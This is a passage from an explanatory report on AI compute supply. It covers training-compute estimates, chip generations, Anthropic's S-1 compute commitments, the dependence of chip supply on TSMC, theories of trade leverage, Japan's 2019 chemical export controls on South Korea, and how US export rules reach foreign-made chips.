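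OpenAI shifted its effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Performance at this stage also improves with more compute, but along a differently shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that performance climbs steeply and then levels off. Some changes to the method raised that final level, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which few universities could afford.

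Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute let o3 solve about half of the puzzles it had been failing.

The final training run accounts for a small part of a frontier developer's spending on compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research. Most of the research spending went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released.

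The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. The research figure is hard to reconcile with another report on the same filing, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which puts the company's total compute bill for the second quarter at $5.6 billion. That would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was less than half that of the second. On either account, Anthropic spent more on research than on serving customers. Even if it had spent nothing on compute in the first quarter,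 subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving customers from the second quarter's $5.6 billion would leave $3.2 billion for research.

AI research may need even more chips as models do more of it themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models would help build their successors. A developer whose models do this can use chips to run the models doing the research as well as to run experiments.

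### How many chips a training run takes

A developer can work out how many chips it needs for a training run with one formula:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. Take a run of 5×10^26 operations, which is about what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The developer wants to finish in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Nvidia's H100 performs 9.894×10^14 operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers, so the developer needs

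5×10^26 ÷ (9.894×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 162,000 chips.

Ordinary training requires chips that can exchange data quickly as well as do the arithmetic. Apple rates the AI circuits in the iPhone 13's A15 chip at 15.8 trillion operations a second, so by the same formula about ten million iPhones could do the arithmetic, and Apple has sold many more than that. But the chips must also repeatedly pool their corrections to the weights, and phones would be too slow at this. If a model has 500 billion weights of two bytes each, a full set of corrections is a terabyte. A phone on a connection of 100 megabits a second would take 22 hours to send it once, and a run needs many thousands of these exchanges. The links on a B300 could send it in about a second.

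Ordinary server processors sit in data centres with good networks, but their memory is too slow. Twelve channels of standard server memory deliver about 0.6 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B300.

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that reduces the need for fast links by having groups of chips work separately and exchange results about 500 times less often. It could let a developer spread one training run over several distant data centres, but each site would still need accelerators.

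Older accelerators can do the work. Here is the same run on three generations of Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed | Energy used by the chips | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 515,000 | 445 GWh | $1.7 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 162,000 | 245 GWh | $0.9 billion |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 64,000 | 194 GWh | $0.7 billion |

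The energy column shows each chip's rated power (400, 700 and 1,400 watts) multiplied by the hours of the run, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. The assumed rents are $1.50, $2.50 and $5 per chip per hour, round numbers close to what cloud companies charged in 2025. Different rents would change the last column a lot, but a B300 does the work of eight A100s, so an A100 is the cheaper choice only if it rents for less than an eighth of the B300's price.

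On these assumptions, a developer with A100s pays more than twice as much rent and uses more than twice as much electricity as one with B300s. Switching from H100s to B300s saves much less, about a fifth of both rent and electricity.

The table understates the A100's disadvantage because it leaves out the added difficulty of running half a million chips together instead of 64,000. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 515,000 A100s would stop about every six minutes, and one on 64,000 B300s about every 47 minutes. Software can save the state of a run and restart it quickly, but the A100 run would need about ten restarts an hour for three months. The A100 also has no circuits for eight-bit floating-point numbers, which developers now use for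 much of their training. The B300 runs twice as fast with these as with sixteen-bit numbers, so one B300 could match sixteen A100s instead of eight.

The gap is smaller for serving users, where memory speed is often the limiting factor. The A100's memory delivers 2 terabytes per second, a quarter of the B300's rate, but the two chips are nearly equal in memory speed per watt of rated power. Companies therefore have good reason to keep using old chips to serve customers and run small experiments after they have stopped using them for the largest training runs.

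Other companies besides Nvidia also make each generation of chips much better than the last. Amazon promised that Trainium3 would offer more than four times the compute and four times the energy efficiency of its previous Trainium system, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). A developer that has to stay on old chips falls further behind with every release, even if its own costs never rise.

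### Designing a chip is not manufacturing one

Google and Amazon already design their own accelerators, and OpenAI has been developing one with Broadcom. Palazzolo and Gardizy report in *Anthropic in Talks to Buy AI Chips From U.K. Startup* that Anthropic has held talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip and with a British start-up about buying its chips.

A company that designs its own chip can fit it to its own models and stop paying Nvidia's profit margin. The newsletter Memorandum points out that designing a chip does not give the company control over manufacturing. If Anthropic designed its own chip, it would still need leading-edge wafers, packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, and would compete for all three with its current chip suppliers.

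An AI developer that tried to make its own chips would need years to build a factory, even with unlimited money. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. TSMC already had the manufacturing process, the engineers and a place in ASML's queue for lithography machines, none of which a developer would have at the start.

### What Anthropic told investors

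Anthropic supports the statements about compute in its S-1 with figures and contracts, so they are worth reading even though many risks listed in an S-1 never happen. US law makes a company liable for misleading investors in the filing, so its lawyers list every serious risk they can think of.

Anthropic says that its ability to build and sell frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini). Most of its capacity depends on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mainly in East Asia, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險* (翁, 2026) highlights Anthropic's warnings that natural disasters or conflict could hit chip production in Taiwan and that high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and the United States is in short supply.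 *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) adds that Anthropic thinks a war or blockade in the Taiwan Strait could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. It also says that American export controls have already affected how the world's chips are allocated.

Early reports disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised to spend, partly because they counted different leases. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion, Kahn as much as $750 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November gave a single total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter.

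Anthropic may not have to pay about $213.8 billion of its commitments, because the agreements allow termination or depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). It owes much of the rest whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is due a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The company owns little hardware itself. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

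Anthropic's third-quarter results give a better idea of how badly it wanted chips. It bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term deals. Rijo reports that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, mainly because of this compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Anthropic chose to pay the higher price and report a loss just before selling shares rather than turn customers away or slow its research.

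Anthropic's suppliers also have reasons to put its needs second. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the company, buy its models and sell competing AI products. Anthropic warns that in a shortage they could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX, which owns a large number of Nvidia chips, has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, but its AI division also competes with Anthropic. Either side can cancel at least one of the SpaceX contracts, worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take back the compute.

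Anthropic has responded with a plan called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five years. The plan is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies, but the data centres need the same kinds of chips.

### Many suppliers, one foundry

OpenAI also spread its orders. In the autumn of 2025 it announced these agreements within about six weeks:

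| Supplier | What OpenAI was to receive |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems |
| Samsung and SK hynix | Memory, with a target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of accelerators |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of accelerators to OpenAI's design |
| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud capacity over seven years |

Some of these were letters of intent, which either side could abandon, so the totals show what OpenAI wanted more than what it would receive. The memory agreement is the most telling because OpenAI, a company that sells software, went beyond chip designers and cloud companies to deal directly with memory manufacturers. Anthropic did something similar when it named Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as strategic infrastructure partners, according to Penchan's *compute and supply chain*.

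Buying from several chip designers helps a developer if one of them raises its prices, delivers late or favours another customer. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, and it spent years on software that moves work between them. It can therefore credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere, which a developer tied to Nvidia's software could not do.

Buying from several chip designers protects a developer much less against trouble at the foundry than against trouble at one designer. Penchan notes that TSMC makes almost all of the Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips and then packages them with CoWoS. Suppose a developer buys a third of its chips from each of three designers, and each designer gets 90% of its silicon from TSMC. The developer loses a third of its supply if one designer fails, but 90% if TSMC stops production, the same share it would lose if it bought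 every chip from one designer. A Samsung-made chip would reduce this risk, which may be one reason for Anthropic's talks. The reduction would probably be small at first because Samsung makes far fewer leading-edge chips than TSMC.

### Better algorithms and cheap copies

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, a developer without many chips could wait two years and match the example run with an eighth of the compute, using about 20,000 H100s instead of 162,000.

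In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) gave the standard argument that efficiency gains spread any particular ability more widely but do not by themselves close the gap between leaders and followers. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and a new method makes every chip ten times as productive, the follower can now build what only the leader could build before. But the leader can use the method too, and still has ten times the follower's effective compute. The gap could widen if the leader keeps its methods secret.

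Large developers may also gain more from new methods than small developers do. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the previous decade's improvements on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They could account for less than a tenfold gain, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the difference came from methods whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was an exceptional change, and it is unclear whether later improvements follow the same pattern. Finding improvements also takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas that fail.

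A stronger objection is that a developer can train its model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. By the formula above, training an existing model with 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of a better model's output takes 4.2×10^21 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 5×10^26 run. A thousand H100s could finish it in about three hours. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that small models trained this way can become much better at mathematics and programming. Anthropic treats distillation as a threat to its business and says that outsiders have tried to copy its models by sending them many systematic queries, as Zhou reports.

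The three hours do not include pretraining the 70-billion-weight model, which somebody has to do first. On 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, that takes another 6×10^24 operations. The follower also has to wait for the leader to release something worth copying, and the leader can limit access or block suspicious accounts. A copied model needs as many chips to serve its users as an original of the same size. Distillation can bring a follower close to the frontier with little compute beyond pretraining, but it is a poor way to get past the leader or to supply a large market.

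### Power and money as rival limits

For a time, some companies had more chips than they could power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was a shortage of buildings with power that were close enough to completion. When power is the constraint, more chips add no computing capacity, so a supplier that withholds them does little harm. By late 2026 the memory makers had sold out and TSMC had no spare wafers, so chips were at least as scarce as power.

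A shortage of power also makes advanced chips more valuable. With 100 megawatts for the chips alone, a developer can run 250,000 A100s or about 71,000 B300s, and the B300s do 2.3 times as much work. They do about a quarter more work than H100s using the same power. A country with plenty of cheap electricity can partly make up for this by running more of the older chips, if it can get them.

A shortage of money could also limit how much computing power AI developers can get. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the case that it will not, at least soon, using one Anthropic project as an example. When Anthropic announced the project in November 2025, it planned to invest $50 billion and had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion. It did not need to raise most of the money itself. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a new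 company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, that company can sell the chips, and Broadcom covers most of the remaining loss, up to $29 billion. Another $15.2 billion of loans, partly guaranteed by Google, paid for five data centres.

Broadcom's guarantee lowered the cost of the loans. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last. Epoch AI takes these lenders' willingness to lend at all as evidence that finance is unlikely to be the next limit.

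The evidence comes from one company during a boom, and the guarantors profit from selling the chips. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google would lose sales just as their guarantees came due, and they might not offer new ones. Anthropic looks safe for the next year. According to AdValorem, it has to pay about $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. It will need much more revenue to pay for later years, and many of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice.

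## When dependence gives a state leverage

A state can use others' dependence as leverage only under certain conditions, which economists and political scientists have studied since the 1940s. Frontier developers depend on TSMC, for example, but that does not let Taiwan's government tell them how to train their models.

### Dependence, bottlenecks and chokepoints

A buyer depends on a supplier if losing that supplier would do it serious harm. The harm just after a cut-off can be very different from the harm after the buyer has had time to adjust. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called the first sensitivity and the second vulnerability. Taiwan's chip factories were sensitive to the loss of Qatari helium in 2026 but not very vulnerable, because they found American helium within months.

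Interdependence is rarely equal. Apple relied on LG Innotek for one part of the iPhone 13's camera, but LG Innotek relied on Apple for most of its sales. Ending the relationship would have delayed Apple's phones, but it might have ruined LG Innotek, so Apple probably had more leverage.

A bottleneck limits output only while the shortage lasts. A chokepoint is a stage that has so few suppliers, and takes so long to replace, that whoever controls it can cut others off. Nearly all leading-edge wafers came from TSMC in 2025, so they were a chokepoint for AI chips even though they were not the bottleneck. Buildings with electric power were a bottleneck for Microsoft that year, but no single supplier could have cut off the company's access to them.

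Leverage is the ability to change another party's behavior by threatening to withhold something, or by offering it. A state may also withhold a good to keep a rival weak, without demanding anything in return. This requires most of the same conditions, but the target cannot end the restriction by making concessions.

### Hirschman on trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade makes a state more powerful in two ways. One is the "supply effect", in which imports give the state goods that make it stronger, such as metals for weapons. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian writing for interest.co.nz, sees the same effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and shift their trade toward reliable partners.

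The "influence effect" comes from a trading partner's fear of losing the trade. Hirschman thought it depended on how much the partner gained from trading, how long and painful its search for other markets or suppliers would be, and how much political power those who would lose from a break in trade had at home.

His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany supplied 52% of Bulgaria's imports and bought 59% of its exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade in either direction. If trade between them had stopped, Bulgaria would have lost most of its export market and Germany would have lost very little. Germany had helped create this imbalance by paying more than other buyers. On this view, a state builds leverage by trading on generous terms and starts to lose that leverage when it stops doing so.

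### Farrell and Newman on networks

Hirschman looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked at whole networks. They argue that many global networks grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with authority over a hub can put pressure on countries that hardly trade with it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes this leverage as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in the network.

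SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, is their clearest case. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. Nobody had designed it as a weapon, but it gave governments two kinds of power:

- The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks that were under sanctions.
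- The panopticon effect is the power to watch what passes through. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorists' money.

A state may be able to monitor what passes through a hub or cut others off from it, but not both. American agencies could collect a great deal of the world's internet traffic, but Farrell and Newman found that the United States had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut another country off. A government therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. Where several states share the hubs, they may also have to act together.

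The theory fits chips less well than payments. Banks need SWIFT for every message, whereas an accelerator keeps working for years after its sale, so cutting off a buyer only stops it from getting new chips. The panopticon effect is weaker too. A government can learn from an export licence application who is buying a chip and for what stated purpose, but not which models the buyer later trains.

### The conditions

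Together, these arguments give the conditions under which a state can use its hold over a good. The conditions about the target come from Hirschman's book, and those about authority and cooperation come from Farrell and Newman's article. Catching breaches is a practical need in any embargo.

1. The good is essential. Without it, the target cannot do what it wants, or can do it only at far greater cost.
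2. Few suppliers make it.
3. The state has authority over those suppliers, and its law allows it to stop the sale.
4. The other states with suppliers go along, or at least do not fill the gap.
5. The state can detect breaches and stop them.
6. The target cannot replace the good in time.
7. The target cannot retaliate at a cost the state will not bear.

All seven conditions have to hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them would hold is about 48% (0.9 to the seventh power). In practice they are not independent. For example, a price high enough to attract smugglers also attracts new manufacturers.

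Most of these conditions can also be partly met. A target that smuggles in a tenth of the chips it needs still lacks the rest, so smuggling weakens a restriction without ending it. What counts as "in time" also depends on the restriction's purpose. A two-year delay might be enough to keep a rival behind during a war, but far too short to keep it behind permanently.

### Market share and replacement time

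Economists usually measure how few suppliers a market has with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which takes part of its name from Hirschman because his 1945 book used a version of it. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, in percent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. A supplier with 90% of the market adds 8,100 by itself. Three suppliers with 50, 30 and 20% give a score of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

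A state's leverage depends more on countries' market shares than on companies' shares. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory scored about 3,900 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration in the second quarter of 2026. Two of them are South Korean and together held 83% of the market, so the score by country was about 7,200.

The index doesn't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Suppose a country buys all of a cleaning chemical from one foreign company, but other companies could start making it within six months. The country also buys 40% of its supply of a machine part from another foreign company and 20% from each of three others, which have no spare capacity, and a new factory would take ten years. The index is 10,000 for the chemical and 2,800 for the part, even though the part's main supplier would take much longer to replace.

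Now both companies stop selling, and the country has three months' supply of each good in storage. It loses six months' supply of the chemical, and storage reduces the shortfall to three months' supply. It loses 40% of ten years' supply of the part, or four years' worth, and storage reduces that to 3.75 years' worth. The shortfall is fifteen times as large for the part, which has the much lower index. Losing the chemical completely could still do more damage in those three months than this calculation suggests, if factories cannot run without it.

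Japan has 88% of the market for machines that move wafers around a factory, and the United States has 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers very briefly. Despite the similar shares, Lin considers the heating tools a much more significant chokepoint because they are needed at several steps of chipmaking, whereas the wafer handlers are fairly simple and five other countries already make them.

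### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter export controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and screens: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. The previous year, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs ties the restrictions to that ruling. Japan's government said instead that it had found problems in how South Korea handled sensitive goods.

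Japan still allowed the exports, but companies now had to apply for a licence for each contract, with details of the product and its user. Before, they had been able to cover many shipments with one bulk licence. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters, stressed in *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* that only certain grades needed a licence. But the best grades were the ones that mattered. Makioka and Zhang (2024) report in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* that the photoresist for EUV lithography made up less than 1% of its customs category by weight and cost $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram.

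That October, ETNews reported that South Korean companies feared they would have to shut their factories. Their fear was reasonable, since a new photoresist takes up to two years to develop, according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, one of the main photoresist makers (Taipei Times, 2019).

Makioka and Zhang compared these exports with Japan's sales of similar products and its sales to other countries. They estimate that the restrictions cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8% in the first three months, and these exports were still well down in 2021. They found no clear fall for the other two chemicals, partly because the customs figures mix restricted grades with ordinary ones. Japan also issued its first individual licence within six weeks, and in December it brought back three-year bulk licences for some photoresist.

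Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* gives Japan's share of South Korean imports before and after, from the Korea International Trade Association:

| Chemical | Use | 2019 | 2022 | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etches and cleans wafers | 32.2% | 7.7% | Taiwan, the US, South Korean plants |
| Photoresist | Takes the printed pattern | 88.3% | 77.4% | Belgium, one South Korean maker from late 2022 |
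| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible screens | 42.9% | 33.3% | South Korean plants |

South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride fastest. The chemical company Soulbrain finished a plant for the high-purity liquid in early 2020, and another company began mass-producing high-purity hydrogen fluoride that summer. Both only had to make a known product pure enough, and the government subsidised the effort. The 32% in the table understates how much South Korea had relied on Japan, because the customs category includes cheaper grades, which came mostly from China.

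The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the first three months, mainly because the price per kilogram jumped, which suggests that Samsung had begun buying the EUV grade there. Samsung had got around Japan's restrictions, even though its supplier was a joint venture between a Belgian research institute and JSR, a Japanese company.

The feared shutdowns did not happen, but the restrictions may have temporarily disrupted other trade. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany almost stopped in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that chipmakers put off installing machines they might lack the chemicals to run. Demand for memory chips was also weak that year, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the restrictions.

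South Korea retaliated within weeks by announcing that it would remove Japan from its list of favoured trading partners and end an agreement to share military intelligence, according to a timeline by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). It later complained to the World Trade Organization. The policy also hurt Japanese exporters. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a hydrogen fluoride maker, fell by 88% in one quarter, according to Kwon's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

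The chemicals were essential, and few companies made the purest grades. But Japan's controls did not reach JSR's plant in Belgium, other countries were free to sell, and South Korea could replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year. The case is weaker evidence of what a full embargo on photoresist would have done, because Japan kept approving sales.

Japan eventually got much of what it wanted on the court ruling. In March 2023 South Korea's government proposed that a Korean foundation should pay the victims. Ten days later Japan agreed to restore bulk licences for all three chemicals, and South Korea agreed to drop its complaint, according to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023). South Korea's election of a president who wanted to repair relations with Japan, Yoon Suk Yeol, explains this better than the restrictions do. By then Japan had lost most of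 its hold over hydrogen fluoride, though it could still offer to lift the restrictions.

### Companies hold the positions, not states

One objection is that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia are companies that want to sell their products and have no wish to serve as tools of foreign policy. JSR's sales from Belgium show how far a company's interests can differ from those of its home government.

Farrell and Newman accept that companies build the hubs, usually for profit and without thinking about security. They answer that companies must still obey the law wherever they have offices, factories and staff. This is true, but governments differ in what their laws let them forbid. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, found important gaps between the export-control laws of the United States and those of its allies.

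Companies can also weaken a state's leverage by moving production abroad. Mizuho Bank's industry research department (2023) concluded that Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers might have kept more of their South Korean business if they had built plants there or exported from other countries. Moving production is practical for a chemical company but much harder for a leading-edge chipmaker, as TSMC found in Arizona, so a government's leverage over a foundry should last longer than its leverage over a chemical maker.

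### Leverage can shrink when a state uses it

A more serious objection is that each time a state uses this leverage, the target learns to do without its exports, and the plants built to replace them keep running after the threat has gone. Mizuho, for example, expected that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride would not recover even after the restrictions ended, because South Korean chipmakers had little reason to give up a local product of equal purity.

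Photoresist fits less well, because Japan still supplied more than three quarters of South Korea's imports three years later, and the first South Korean producer of EUV photoresist had only just started. South Korea has had similarly uneven results with minerals under Chinese export controls. It found other sources of gallium and germanium but remains exposed in indium, graphite and tungsten, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *How China's Export Controls Accelerated South Korea's Mineral Diversification*. The effect of using leverage seems to depend mostly on how hard the good is to replace, and even a highly motivated target can fail to replace it.

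A state that holds back from cutting off supply can still lose its leverage. If the target expects a cut-off, it will start looking for substitutes before one comes, and the state may have nothing left to withhold. The argument for waiting is strongest when the target still feels safe enough to keep buying.

Targets may also accept higher costs for longer than a supplier state expects. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, told Asia Economy that South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that could have cost 100. That premium of 10 to 20 percent is small compared with what a chipmaker could lose if production stopped for months.

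## How US law reaches chips made abroad

TSMC makes most AI accelerators in Taiwan, and a chip can go from there to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States. The US government still claims authority over such sales, on the grounds that the factory used American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

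### Lists and licences

BIS assigns a code to each entry on the Commerce Control List, its list of controlled goods, software and technology. Advanced computing chips are under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for hardware. The code and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. An exporter that needs one applies to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS almost always refuses applications subject to a "presumption of denial", but may approve those subject to "case-by-case review".

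BIS also keeps a list of buyers called the Entity List. A company on it may need a licence even for goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, has been on the list since 2019. Listed companies could get around the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries with other names, so BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended them to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another is covered.

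That extension was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension came during a trade truce in which China put off some restrictions of its own. It now runs until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *New Rules Snag Affiliates of Sanctioned Entities in Export Web*, a summary of federal regulations.

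Under some controls, an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the buyer will put the good to a forbidden use. The regulations count awareness of a high probability of such use as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions.

### A chip designed in China and made in Taiwan

Until 2020, Huawei's engineers in Shenzhen designed phone processors, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and assemblers in China put them into phones. No American company made or sold those chips. But TSMC's factories contained American machines, and Huawei's engineers used American design software.

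The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. In May 2020 BIS used it to require a licence for Huawei-designed chips made abroad with American equipment, and in August it extended the requirement to nearly all foreign-made chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, though Huawei was then its second-largest customer.

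In October 2022 BIS applied the same method to AI chips for the whole of China. It last rewrote the test in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Suppose a British start-up designs an accelerator, TSMC makes it, and a company in Shanghai wants to buy it. The test then works roughly like this:

1. The chip has to be a controlled type. A fast enough accelerator comes under 3A090.
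2. American technology has to have played a part in making it. It is enough that a major machine in the factory is itself a product of American technology. TSMC's factories meet this condition because they rely on American deposition and etching tools.
3. The destination has to be one that the rule covers. Since January 2025 that has meant anywhere in the world.

The start-up's chip is therefore subject to American rules even though the designer is British and the factory is in Taiwan. The start-up needs a licence to sell it to the company in Shanghai, but not to sell it to a British university. The chip stays subject to American rules after the sale, so the university would need a licence to pass it on to Shanghai.

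A foundry in Taiwan has strong reasons to obey American officials, even though they cannot seize wafers there. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful sale and add the company to the Entity List. A listing could cut a foundry off from the spare parts, software and engineers that keep its American machines running. The US legal claim to control foreign-made chips therefore depends on the chokepoints in chipmaking equipment. If a factory used no American technology, the second condition would not be met, and the United States would lose its claim to control that factory's chips.

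### Measuring a chip's performance

A rule that named particular products would be out of date as soon as Nvidia renamed one, so BIS measures performance instead. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast with eight-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the score is the same. If the scores differ, the highest counts. The B300 scores 40,000 with sixteen-bit numbers (2,500 × 16) and 60,000 with four-bit numbers (15,000 × 4), so its TPP is 60,000.

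These are the Nvidia chips that have mattered most in the dispute over sales to China:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2.0 | Since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 2.0 | Since October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | Since April 2025 |
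| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Since its launch |
| B300 | 60,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Since its launch |

### October 2022 and October 2023

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 just reached both limits. The rule also restricted chipmaking tools for advanced Chinese factories and stopped Americans from working for those factories without a licence.

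Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced. Selling them to China was legal, and Chinese customers lost fairly little performance. Slower links slow down large training runs, but developers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data.

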